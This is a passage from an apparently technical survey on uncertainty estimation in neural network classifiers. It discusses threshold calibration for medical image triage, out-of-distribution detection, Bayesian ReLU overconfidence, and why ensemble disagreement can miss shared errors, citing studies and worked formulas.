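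Thresholds can also be unstable when all the images come from the same source. Sadib and colleagues set thresholds separately for each of the five test splits, each time using 400 images from the same collection. Across the splits, the lower probability limit ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, the upper one from 0.55 to 0.92, and the share of images sent for review from 23% to 39%. Few of the 400 images had a low probability of malignancy, so one or two labels could move the lower limit a long way. Small samples also explain why loosening the gate did not steadily reduce review of the outside images. The share reviewed fell to 63% at the 80% gate but rose to 74% at the 90% gate, because each setting had its own probability limits and the stricter limits at 90% deferred more images than the looser gate let through.

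### What new labels can repair

Sadib and colleagues recommend recalibrating the system and validating its thresholds at each site, but they tested neither. How much these steps could help depends on which part has failed.

If only prevalence has changed, the formula above is enough. To use it, a hospital needs an estimate of how common the disease is among its own patients, which it may already have from past records without labelling new images.

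If the probabilities are wrong in some other way but still rank the cases well, the hospital can label a sample of its own cases and fit a new correction. Sørensen and colleagues fitted their temperature at the original site, but one fitted on local data can reflect the classifier's error rate at the hospital. The corrected probabilities would then match the actual frequencies, and a threshold on them would again give a known level of risk.

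If the hospital has already fixed a threshold, it needs 59 accepted answers with no errors, or 153 with three errors, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If the classifier accepts one image in five, 153 accepted answers require about 765 labelled images. Choosing among many thresholds on the same sample requires more images, because the threshold that looks best may do so by chance.

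Recalibration that only rescales confidence cannot fix a poor ranking, because it keeps the cases in the same order. A new threshold then only picks another point on the same risk-coverage curve. On the Indian retina photographs, the point-estimate network had an error rate of 13.8% on all images, 12.4% after referring half of them and 14.6% after referring 70%. A clinic that wanted an error rate of 5% could not have reached it at any of these levels. For the ensemble of mean-field networks, the corresponding figures were 13.0%, 6.3% and 6.0%, so changing the threshold would at least have lowered the error rate. A clinic using the point-estimate network would have to improve the classifier, for example by training it further on local images.

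Some failures can be fixed without labels. Seligmann and colleagues tested networks on tissue images from several hospitals and traced the loss of accuracy on new images largely to the statistics that batch normalisation stores during training. When they used statistics from the test images instead, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images disappeared. This fix works only if the stored statistics caused the loss.

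New labels can also show that some apparent errors come from differences in scoring rather than from the classifier. Rodent sleep scoring has no universally accepted conventions. In the sleep study, one person scored the company's recordings, and two people independently scored those from the outside laboratories. A window counted as a mistake may therefore reflect a difference in how scorers separate the sleep stages. If scorers from the original laboratory and the new one label the same sample, their disagreement gives a rough measure of how much of the apparent error rate comes from the labels.

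Without labels, a hospital can detect only part of the problem. In the thyroid study, the share of images passing the 50% gate fell to 20.5%, which staff could notice within days from the length of the review queue. They would have to wait for biopsy results to learn that 38% of the biopsy recommendations at the 80% gate were for benign nodules.

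## Inputs from classes or sources absent from training

A classifier can predict only the classes it learned. If an input's true class is missing, every possible prediction is wrong, so recognising the input as unfamiliar and detecting the error are the same task. The tasks differ for all other unusual inputs, such as a damaged image or a scan from another hospital, because the correct class is still one the classifier can predict.

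A classifier can be given an extra output for "none of these", trained on examples of other things. In their 2025 critique of out-of-distribution detection, Li and colleagues trained a network on two classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers to train the extra output. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra output works only if its designers can anticipate the kinds of unfamiliar input it will meet. Li and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it saw an outlier. This improved detection of most kinds of new class, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of familiar classes.

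Bayesian methods can flag unfamiliar inputs without examples of outliers if the sampled networks make different predictions on those inputs. Whether they do depends on the functions the networks compute away from the training data.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Many classifiers are built from units that output $\max(0,u)$, called rectified linear units or ReLUs. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. Suppose an input $x$ moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, so that the network sees $\delta x$ for larger and larger $\delta$. The network has only finitely many on-off patterns, and beyond some distance the pattern stops changing. From there on, the raw score for each class $k$ is

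$$z_k(\delta x) = a_k\,\delta + b_k .$$

The gap between the two highest scores now grows in proportion to the distance $\delta$, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\,\delta$, the confidence is 62% at $\delta=1$ and 99.3% at $\delta=10$. Temperature scaling only delays this, because it divides the gap by a fixed number. By an earlier theorem, the confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) asked in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* what changes if the weights have a Gaussian distribution.

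The simplest case has two classes and a single feature that equals the distance $\delta$. Let the last-layer weight $w$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The raw score $w\delta$ then has mean $\mu\delta$ and variance $s^2\delta^2$. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu\,\delta}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,s^2\delta^2}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right) \quad\text{as } \delta\to\infty .$$

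For large $\delta$ the 1 under the root stops mattering and $\delta$ cancels. The table gives the confidence for $\mu=2$.

| Distance $\delta$ | One network ($s=0$) | $s=1$ | $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

At large $\delta$, each sampled network assigns a probability near 1 to one class if its weight is positive and to the other if it is negative. The average prediction therefore approaches the share of samples with a positive weight, which is 97.7% for $s=1$ and 74.8% for $s=3$. The approximation gives slightly lower values. The limit is below 1 only because some sampled weights are negative, and it can still be high enough for most systems to accept the answer, as they would at a confidence of 0.96. In this simple case, confidence rises with distance, so an input at $\delta=10$ looks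 safer than one at $\delta=1$.

For a real network with many features and a Gaussian over the last layer, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the weights vary least. More training data usually shrink this variance, which raises the bound towards 1. The theorem covers two classes. Within the approximation, averaging leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, so the bound costs no accuracy.

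Kristiadi and colleagues tested the last-layer Laplace approximation on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, using images of random noise multiplied by 100 as the unfamiliar inputs. For two CIFAR-10 classes, the ordinary network's average confidence was 98.9% on the noise and 96.3% on real test images, so its confidence separated noise from real images worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.11. The Laplace version's average confidence on the noise was 50.6%, and its AUROC was 0.995. This result is less impressive because they had chosen the width of the prior partly to make confidence on noise images low, and because average confidence on the real images also fell, to 76.4%.

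The same method failed in one case with more than two classes. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits still had 99.9% confidence on scaled noise after the last-layer treatment. A more detailed Gaussian over the weights of all the layers reduced its confidence to 55.6%.

In practice, unfamiliar inputs rarely resemble scaled noise, which Kristiadi and colleagues concede is no longer an image. A photograph of a new class has pixel values in the usual range, so we can infer little about it from a limit at infinite distance. When the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers, the last-layer treatment raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.958 to 0.964 and that of a CIFAR-100 network from 0.788 to 0.804.

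Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) remove this high limit in a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. The limit arises because the mean score and its standard deviation both grow like $\delta$, so their ratio settles at a constant. The paper adds a random function, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features, whose variance grows like $\delta^3$. The ratio then shrinks like $\delta/\delta^{1.5}$, and with $C$ classes the confidence falls to $1/C$. The added variance is close to zero near the training data, so it hardly changes predictions there, and the function can be added to a network that has already been trained.

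### A correct posterior can be certain away from the data

These repairs assume that uncertainty should rise away from the data and that a better approximation would make it do so. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, dispute the second assumption. If only two functions are possible and they differ at every input, then once the data show which one is right, no uncertainty remains anywhere, even in regions with no data. The disagreement score is therefore zero for every unfamiliar input, even though the inference is exact.

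Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but the prior still gives some more probability than others. In a ReLU network without the constants $b$ in its units, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the raw output by ten, whatever the weights. An exact observation of the output at $x$ therefore also fixes the output at $10x$ and at $1000x$, and every network in the posterior gives the same output at each of those points.

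D'Angelo and Henning work this out with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. As a Bayesian network gets wider, its prior approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function, and for regression the posterior can then be computed exactly. After one noise-free observation at $x_1$, the remaining variance at a new input $x_*$ is

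$$\text{Var}(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \frac{k(x_*,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)} .$$

A common choice outside neural networks is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ sets how far from an observation the variance is reduced. At a distance of $0.5\,\ell$, 22% of the original variance remains, and at $3\,\ell$, 99.99% remains. Uncertainty is therefore high except near data, as an outlier detector requires. The ReLU kernel instead depends on the angle between two inputs and on their lengths. For $x_*=\delta x_1$ in the network without bias terms, the two terms of the formula cancel, so the remaining variance is zero at any distance.

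On two-dimensional toy data, the uncertainty from the exact posterior of an infinitely wide ReLU network did not reflect where the data lay. For example, when the data formed two concentric rings, ReLU networks were not highly uncertain in the empty centre, where a detector should be. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of ordinary width gave similar results, so the effect is not limited to infinitely wide networks.

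D'Angelo and Henning argue that high uncertainty far from the training data may conflict with good predictions. They fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with one that assumes periodicity. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029) and gave confident predictions far beyond the observed range. That confidence is justified if the pattern continues, but it means that uncertainty no longer flags unfamiliar inputs.

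Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared neural networks with a Gaussian process on classification. They generated points on a plane from two classes that differ in how far they spread from the centre, so they knew the true class probability everywhere. They trained on between 250 and 10,000 points, most within about 30 units of the centre, and tested at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units. They trained each neural method 20 times and kept the run with the best validation loss.

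All the methods were reasonably well calibrated where data were plentiful. At both larger distances from the training data, ReLU ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout mostly gave one class a probability of about 1, with almost no spread among their predictions, and more training data made no difference. The Gaussian process, which used an RBF kernel, stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty. Searching over network sizes and training settings changed the networks' results only for those that had learned the task badly. Using tanh, a bounded activation function, only sometimes raised the uncertainty.

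The networks were sometimes right to be certain. In the sparse outer part of one of the two datasets, their probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process was too cautious. The Gaussian process also failed in an extra test where the two classes were identical. Its fitted variance shrank as data accumulated, until it had almost no uncertainty anywhere. The study covers only two-dimensional data and leaves out the Laplace approximation, SWAG and variational inference, so it doesn't test Kristiadi and colleagues' bound.

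### Replies to the argument

Wilson's expectation that uncertainty should grow away from the data may still hold for suitable priors, so one response is to choose a better prior. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) tries this with ensembles for a problem in reinforcement learning. Ensembles with a ReLU network as the prior became confident in the gaps between clusters of data, although their predictions there were poor. Random ReLU functions are so simple that fitting them at the data points also removes most of their variation in between. A prior whose functions vary throughout the input space kept the gaps uncertain. On eight public datasets, it raised the average AUROC for unfamiliar inputs from 0.749 to 0.844, though the higher figure is from the best of the settings tried.

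D'Angelo and Henning point out that the techniques for giving a network a chosen prior over functions enforce that prior only on a set of inputs picked beforehand. Someone therefore has to decide where the unfamiliar inputs will lie, which is also the difficulty with training on outliers.

Another reply is that toy data exaggerate the problem, and D'Angelo and Henning's results on images support it. They trained Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 1,000 images, and measured how well the posterior variance distinguished other inputs from those digits. With the ReLU kernel, the AUROC was 0.884 for the other eight digits and 0.995 for pictures of clothing. With the RBF kernel, it was 0.849 to 0.892 for the digits and 0.893 to 0.990 for the clothing, depending on the length scale $\ell$. The RBF kernel has the better theoretical case but showed no clear advantage, because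 pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. Some clothing pictures were closer to the training digits than some test digits were.

The argument removes a guarantee but doesn't show that Bayesian detection fails in practice. It also weakens a common kind of evidence. Researchers often introduce a new approximation by showing that it detects outliers better. But if nobody knows how well the exact posterior would detect outliers, better detection can't show that the approximation is closer to the exact posterior.

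### Small training sets

Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect outliers because it vanishes as training data accumulate, yet an airplane is just as unfamiliar to a cat-and-dog classifier that has seen more cats. They illustrated this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that used a last-layer Laplace approximation. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed, and outlier detection worsened until it was nearly the same as with a point estimate.

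If that is right, Bayesian methods should help most when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained a small network on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits, once in the ordinary way and once with mean-field inference, and sampled 500 networks for each prediction. The unfamiliar images were clothing, characters from many alphabets, Japanese characters and letters in unusual fonts. For photographs, they started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, centred the prior on its weights, and used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The unfamiliar images were then house numbers, CIFAR-100 objects, scenes and textures.

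The table shows the AUROC for unfamiliar images, averaged over the four collections. The distance score measures how far an image's raw scores are from those of nearby training images.

| Training images | Ordinary: softmax entropy | Ordinary: distance | Bayesian: entropy of average | Bayesian: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 digits | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
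| 5,000 digits | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 photographs | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

On digits, the Bayesian network's entropy was far better than the ordinary network's, and the gap was widest with 500 images. At that size, however, the ordinary network's distance score did as well as the Bayesian scores. Its raw scores already contained most of the information, which the softmax discarded. The ordinary network was also a weak baseline. With 500 images it classified 84% of digits correctly, against 93% for the Bayesian network, and Raina and Schmah fitted it without a prior while tuning the Bayesian network's prior. They did not try weight decay or a deep ensemble, either of which might have closed part of the gap.

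With pre-trained weights, the advantage shrank to less than 0.01, and mutual information did much worse than plain entropy. Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior, since the digit networks had a more flexible one. Their experiments can't confirm this because the images, architecture and pre-training also changed. They also tested the scores only for detecting unfamiliar images, not for ranking misclassified digits above correct ones.

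### Distances inside one network

Distance scores need no sampled networks. The best known is the Mahalanobis score. Let $h(x)$ be the network's internal representation of an input just before the last layer, $m_c$ the average representation of training class $c$, and $\Sigma_h$ the covariance of the representations around these averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class, measured relative to the usual spread:

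$$d(x) = \min_c\; \big(h(x)-m_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma_h^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-m_c\big)$$

Other versions use the distance to the nearest training images or fit a probability density to the representations. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several such single-pass methods as equal to the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while using a small fraction of an ensemble's computation.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports AUROCs for many scores computed from single networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives one network's results on two collections whose classes resemble ImageNet's (SSB-hard and NINCO) and two that differ more. GEN is a modified entropy of the predicted probabilities, and ViM combines the network's internal representation with its raw class scores.

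| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.940 |
| GEN | 0.806 | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.908 | 0.963 |
| ViM | 0.765 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.993 |

The scores that use the internal representation beat softmax confidence on three collections but did slightly worse on SSB-hard. GEN, which uses only the output, beat softmax confidence on all four.

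Distance-based detection fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish the new class. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The representations of cats and dogs overlapped heavily because training didn't require the network to separate them, and detecting the dogs with the Mahalanobis score gave an AUROC of only 0.537. Sampling the weights wouldn't obviously help, because training wouldn't require the other sampled networks to separate cats from dogs either.

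Irrelevant dimensions of the representation also make outliers harder to detect. For four ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues kept only the dimensions that best separated a given set of outliers, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the dimensions that helped with one set made others harder to detect, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

Deep ensembles remain strong alternatives to Bayesian methods. In *probly* (2026), a benchmark published with a software library of the same name, they were clearly better than a single ResNet-50 at detecting that images of textures and plants came from outside ImageNet, but the single network was highly competitive at selective prediction on familiar images. Such rankings vary between training runs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared fifteen methods on a dataset called Turkey, and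 the rankings from two random seeds of the same out-of-distribution test had an average correlation of only 0.57.

Distance scores are worst at flagging errors on familiar inputs. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 resembles many training images, so its representation lies close to theirs, but the network may still be wrong about half the time on such digits. This fits Mucsányi and colleagues' finding that the Mahalanobis score ranked errors poorly on both clean and corrupted photographs. Softmax confidence reflects the ambiguity, which is why some systems use both scores, each with its own threshold.

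Adding softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis score is less reliable. Li and colleagues summed normalised versions of the two, which helped some networks recognise textures but gave no clear advantage on two other collections.

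## Why the sampled networks can agree on a wrong answer

A disagreement score can flag a mistake only if the sampled networks make different predictions for the input. The chest X-ray network that raised false alarms for pneumothorax probably relied on the upper right lung. If all the sampled networks had done the same, their mutual information on those X-rays would have been close to zero.

### Bias and variance

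For one X-ray, let $p$ be the true probability that a patient with such an image has the condition. Let $\hat p$ be the probability from one trained network, and $\bar p$ the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. The expected squared error of a network then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar p - p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-\bar p)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

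Suppose $p$ is 0.02 and three networks give 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. The squared bias is $0.94^2$, or 0.88, and the variance is 0.00007. A disagreement score measures only the variance, so it misses almost the entire error.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue on these grounds that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". They use a version of the decomposition that holds for any proper scoring rule, including the log-likelihood and the Brier score:

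$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{D(p,\bar p)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two predictions are, and $H$ is the matching entropy. For the Brier score, $D$ is the squared distance and $\bar p$ is the plain average. Bias and variance are both epistemic uncertainty, because both come from the model's limited knowledge. But bias depends on the unknown $p$, so sampling more networks cannot reveal the bias.

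A model can be biased because it is too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve. Large neural networks mostly avoid this problem, but they still learn from a finite training set, and regularisation such as weight decay pulls them all towards similar simple functions. Bias can also increase on data from a new source. Networks that relied on the upper right lung may have had little bias on X-rays from the training collection but a lot on those from the other hospital system.

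Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the effect of bias with a deep ensemble that predicts a number instead of a class. Each network outputs a prediction $\hat f(x)$ and an estimate of the noise in the data. The true curve $f(x)$ oscillates quickly at one end, where the data have almost no noise. The networks all missed the oscillations, yet their disagreement there was low and their noise estimates were too high. A network learns the noise level from its own errors on the training data, so its estimate approaches

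$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2 .$$

If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network predicts a variance of 0.26, so its own error looks like noise in the data. The network fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but a score for total uncertainty would still be high. However, this warning depends on training data from the same region. Networks trained at one hospital have no errors from a second hospital to learn from, so their shared mistakes there can come with low total uncertainty.

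### What separate trainings vary

Sampling can also miss part of the variance in a network's predictions. These predictions depend on the training set and on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement reflects only the seed.

Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 training sets from the same source and trained 10 networks on each. A deep ensemble of 10 networks trained on one of these sets showed less variance than all 200 networks together. The other methods they tried, on artificial data and on one real dataset, also gave estimates that were too low. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with labelled data or expert knowledge.

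Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of the variance ensembles miss in classification. They imitated drawing new training sets by randomly reweighting the training examples, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted version. They split the mutual information into a part due to the seeds and a part due to the changed data. The table gives the average data part and the average mutual information of an ordinary ensemble, each as a multiple of the seed part. The last column shows how similarly the ordinary ensemble and the seed part rank the test inputs.

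| Task | Data part ÷ seed part | Ordinary ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed contributed more than the data on every task, and the ordinary ensemble captured most of the seed's contribution. By these figures, the data contributed between about a sixth and a third of the total. The true share may be smaller, because the averages of small ensembles still differ by chance, which probably inflates the estimate of the data's contribution. This inflation should be largest on ImageNet, where each ensemble had only four networks.

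Jain and Bates also prove that, with enough data, their two parts together match the Bayesian mutual information. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, which rules out bias from a wrong model. It also assumes that the data determine the weights. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions can be unrealistic for deep networks.

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows how the second assumption fails in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the weights but not the function. A larger network can also split one unit into two copies. If the original has input weight $w_1$ and output weight $w_2$, the copies can have weights scaled by $\sqrt{c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$:

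$$\sqrt{c}\,w_2\max(0,\sqrt{c}\,w_1x) + \sqrt{1-c}\,w_2\max(0,\sqrt{1-c}\,w_1x) = w_2\max(0,w_1x)$$

This holds for every $c$ between 0 and 1, and weight decay penalises all of these versions equally. The posterior over the weights therefore stays spread out even with unlimited data, while the variance of the predictions falls to zero. Rügamer counts the remaining spread as epistemic uncertainty, but it can't help flag errors because all these networks make the same predictions. So a wide posterior over the weights is not evidence that the sampled networks will disagree about a difficult input.

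### When disagreement equals the error rate

On familiar data, the rate at which networks disagree can be a good guide to their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images with different seeds and counted how often they predicted different classes on test images. The disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels, was close to the test error. For networks that differed only in their starting weights and were trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%.

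They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. Let $\bar p_k(x)$ be the share of all possible trained networks that choose class $k$ for input $x$. Two randomly chosen networks agree on class $k$ with probability $\bar p_k^2$, so

$$\text{disagreement}(x) = 1-\sum_k \bar p_k(x)^2, \qquad \text{error}(x) = 1-\bar p_y(x),$$

where $y$ is the true class and the error is that of a randomly chosen network. Now take all inputs with the same shares $\bar p_1, \bar p_2, \dots$ and assume that the true classes occur in those proportions. Class $k$ is then correct for a share $\bar p_k$ of these inputs, so the average error is $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$, the same as the disagreement.

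Suppose that for each of 100 inputs, 90% of networks choose class A and 10% choose class B, and that 90 of the inputs belong to A and 10 to B. A randomly chosen network makes 9 errors on average among the 90 and another 9 among the 10, an error rate of 18%. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1$, also 18%.

The calibration assumption rules out shared errors, because it requires class A to be right on every input for which all the networks choose A. Suppose instead that the networks all agree on 900 of 1,000 images and are wrong on 45 of those 900. Those 45 images add 4.5 percentage points to the error rate but do not increase the disagreement between networks.

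Even when total disagreement matches total error, disagreement does not identify the individual errors. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that many inputs have more disagreement than error and many others have more error than disagreement. These differences roughly cancel over the whole test set. A hospital could use total disagreement to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to choose which scans to send to a person.

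Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of the ensemble's miscalibration. The bound is loose for the CIFAR-10 networks above, where it allowed a gap of 9.8 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.0.

Jiang and colleagues also tested shifted images with PACS, a collection that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks that started from ImageNet weights, disagreement roughly matched the error, except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. They had no way to predict these exceptions without labels.

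Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The theorem is meant to give an error estimate without labels, but checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on the new data requires labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper, which they revised after seeing a draft of the objection.

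Kirsch and Gal also tested the calibration condition with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first measured calibration on the inputs with the least disagreement, then gradually added inputs with more. Calibration worsened as they added these inputs, both on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. It was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found a similar pattern on ImageNet and PACS. The condition is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar inputs and those with high disagreement, where a warning matters most.

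The experiments also support using disagreement as a signal of error. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, with a roughly constant gap between the two. The calibration measures do not explain this pattern, so it may hold more widely than the theorem does, but nobody can rely on it for a new source without checking.

Kirsch and Gal also point out that the disagreement rate, like the entropy of the average, measures total uncertainty and not just epistemic uncertainty. This is because it depends only on the averaged votes in the formula above. The theorem applies even to a single calibrated network if the two "votes" are random draws from its softmax probabilities.

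### Uncertainty that ordinary data cannot remove

Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and they usually measure it with mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs an example in which the definition and the measure conflict.

There are two kinds of input, 0 and 1, and an unobserved coin flip $J$. Labels for inputs of kind 0 are random and independent of $J$, while the label for any input of kind 1 equals $J$. All the training data are of kind 0, and the task is to predict the label of an input of kind 1.

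No amount of this training data gives any information about $J$, so the best prediction stays at 50% and the mutual information between $J$ and the label stays at $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure, but none of it is by the usual definition, because more data of the same kind never reduce it, although a single labelled example of kind 1 would remove it all.

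Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can reduce and a part that only data from other sources can reduce. For a hospital, the second part would include uncertainty about images from a scanner that none of the training hospitals used.

Young also calculates how fast the uncertainty falls once examples of kind 1 arrive. In a noisy version, the label differs from $J$ in 10% of cases, and the mutual information starts at 0.368 nats. Ten labelled examples of kind 1 reduce it to at most 0.006. The number of training examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the share that are of kind 1. If that share is one in 10,000, a training set of 10,000 would contain one such example on average.

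Extra data from the familiar source can raise mutual information. In another of Young's constructions, it rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145 with 32. A correct epistemic score therefore need not shrink everywhere as the training set grows, although researchers often validate scores by showing that they do.

### Spread that vanishes or depends on the starting weights

The exact posterior in Young's example is uncertain about kind 1, as it should be, whereas the exact posteriors in D'Angelo and Henning's examples are too certain far from the data. Young also proves two results about when the disagreement in an ensemble would not match the true mutual information.

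The first result makes three assumptions. The networks must be able to represent the best possible prediction, and that prediction must be the only one that minimises the training objective. With enough training, every network must reach that prediction, whatever its random seed. The disagreement score must be bounded, change smoothly with the predictions and equal zero when the networks agree. Under these assumptions, disagreement shrinks to zero as training continues, while the true mutual information stays the same. On the noisy example, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, and their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early on to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training. The true value was 0.368 throughout.

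These assumptions describe networks that train on many random versions of a problem, with a new $J$ each time. From labels of kind 1, such networks learn that both values are equally common, so they all predict 50%. An image classifier trains on one dataset, and its training objective doesn't determine its answers for kinds of input missing from that dataset. Even on familiar images, Jiang and colleagues' pairs of real classifiers disagreed 30.7% of the time.

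This collapse is also not dangerous for flagging errors. Each network's prediction is close to 50%, so the softmax confidence of the average is close to its minimum, and a system that uses it would defer the input. Only a score based purely on disagreement among the networks would miss it.

Young's second result concerns a linear model with more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Each network starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$, and training changes them only in the directions that the training inputs cover. In all other directions, the weights keep their starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input $x$ is therefore

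$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ in the directions that the training data don't cover. The exact posterior variance, for a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$, is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which depends on a training setting. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the reported uncertainty without any change in the data. This also means that an ensemble's estimate isn't always a lower bound, as Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating it.

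The factor is the same for every input, however, so in this model the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does. The scale of the starting weights would make a fixed threshold unreliable but would not affect the AUROC. The result also assumes no weight decay. Weight decay would gradually shrink what remains of the starting weights to zero in every network and remove the disagreement.

Young places practical ensembles between these two cases because they use early stopping and tuned starting weights. Neither theorem covers such ensembles, and Young's experiments use only small networks and linear models. The results show that ensemble disagreement need not match the true epistemic uncertainty, but not how large the mismatch is in an image classifier.

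### Large networks and small training sets

In some experiments with ordinary classifiers, disagreement shrinks where theory predicts it should grow. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected mutual information to fall as the training set grows and to rise with the size of the network, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They tested ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, varying the width of simple networks and the number of training images.

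On digits, mutual information fell as the training set grew, as expected, but it also fell as the networks became larger. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, a region called the hole, where it was expected to peak. Accuracy did not drop in the larger networks, so it did not reveal the problem.

An ensemble of ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed clearly more about the images it misclassified than about the others when the training set was large. When the training set was small, disagreement was similar for both groups, which could make errors harder to catch. Below about a thousand training images, disagreement even rose as the training set grew.

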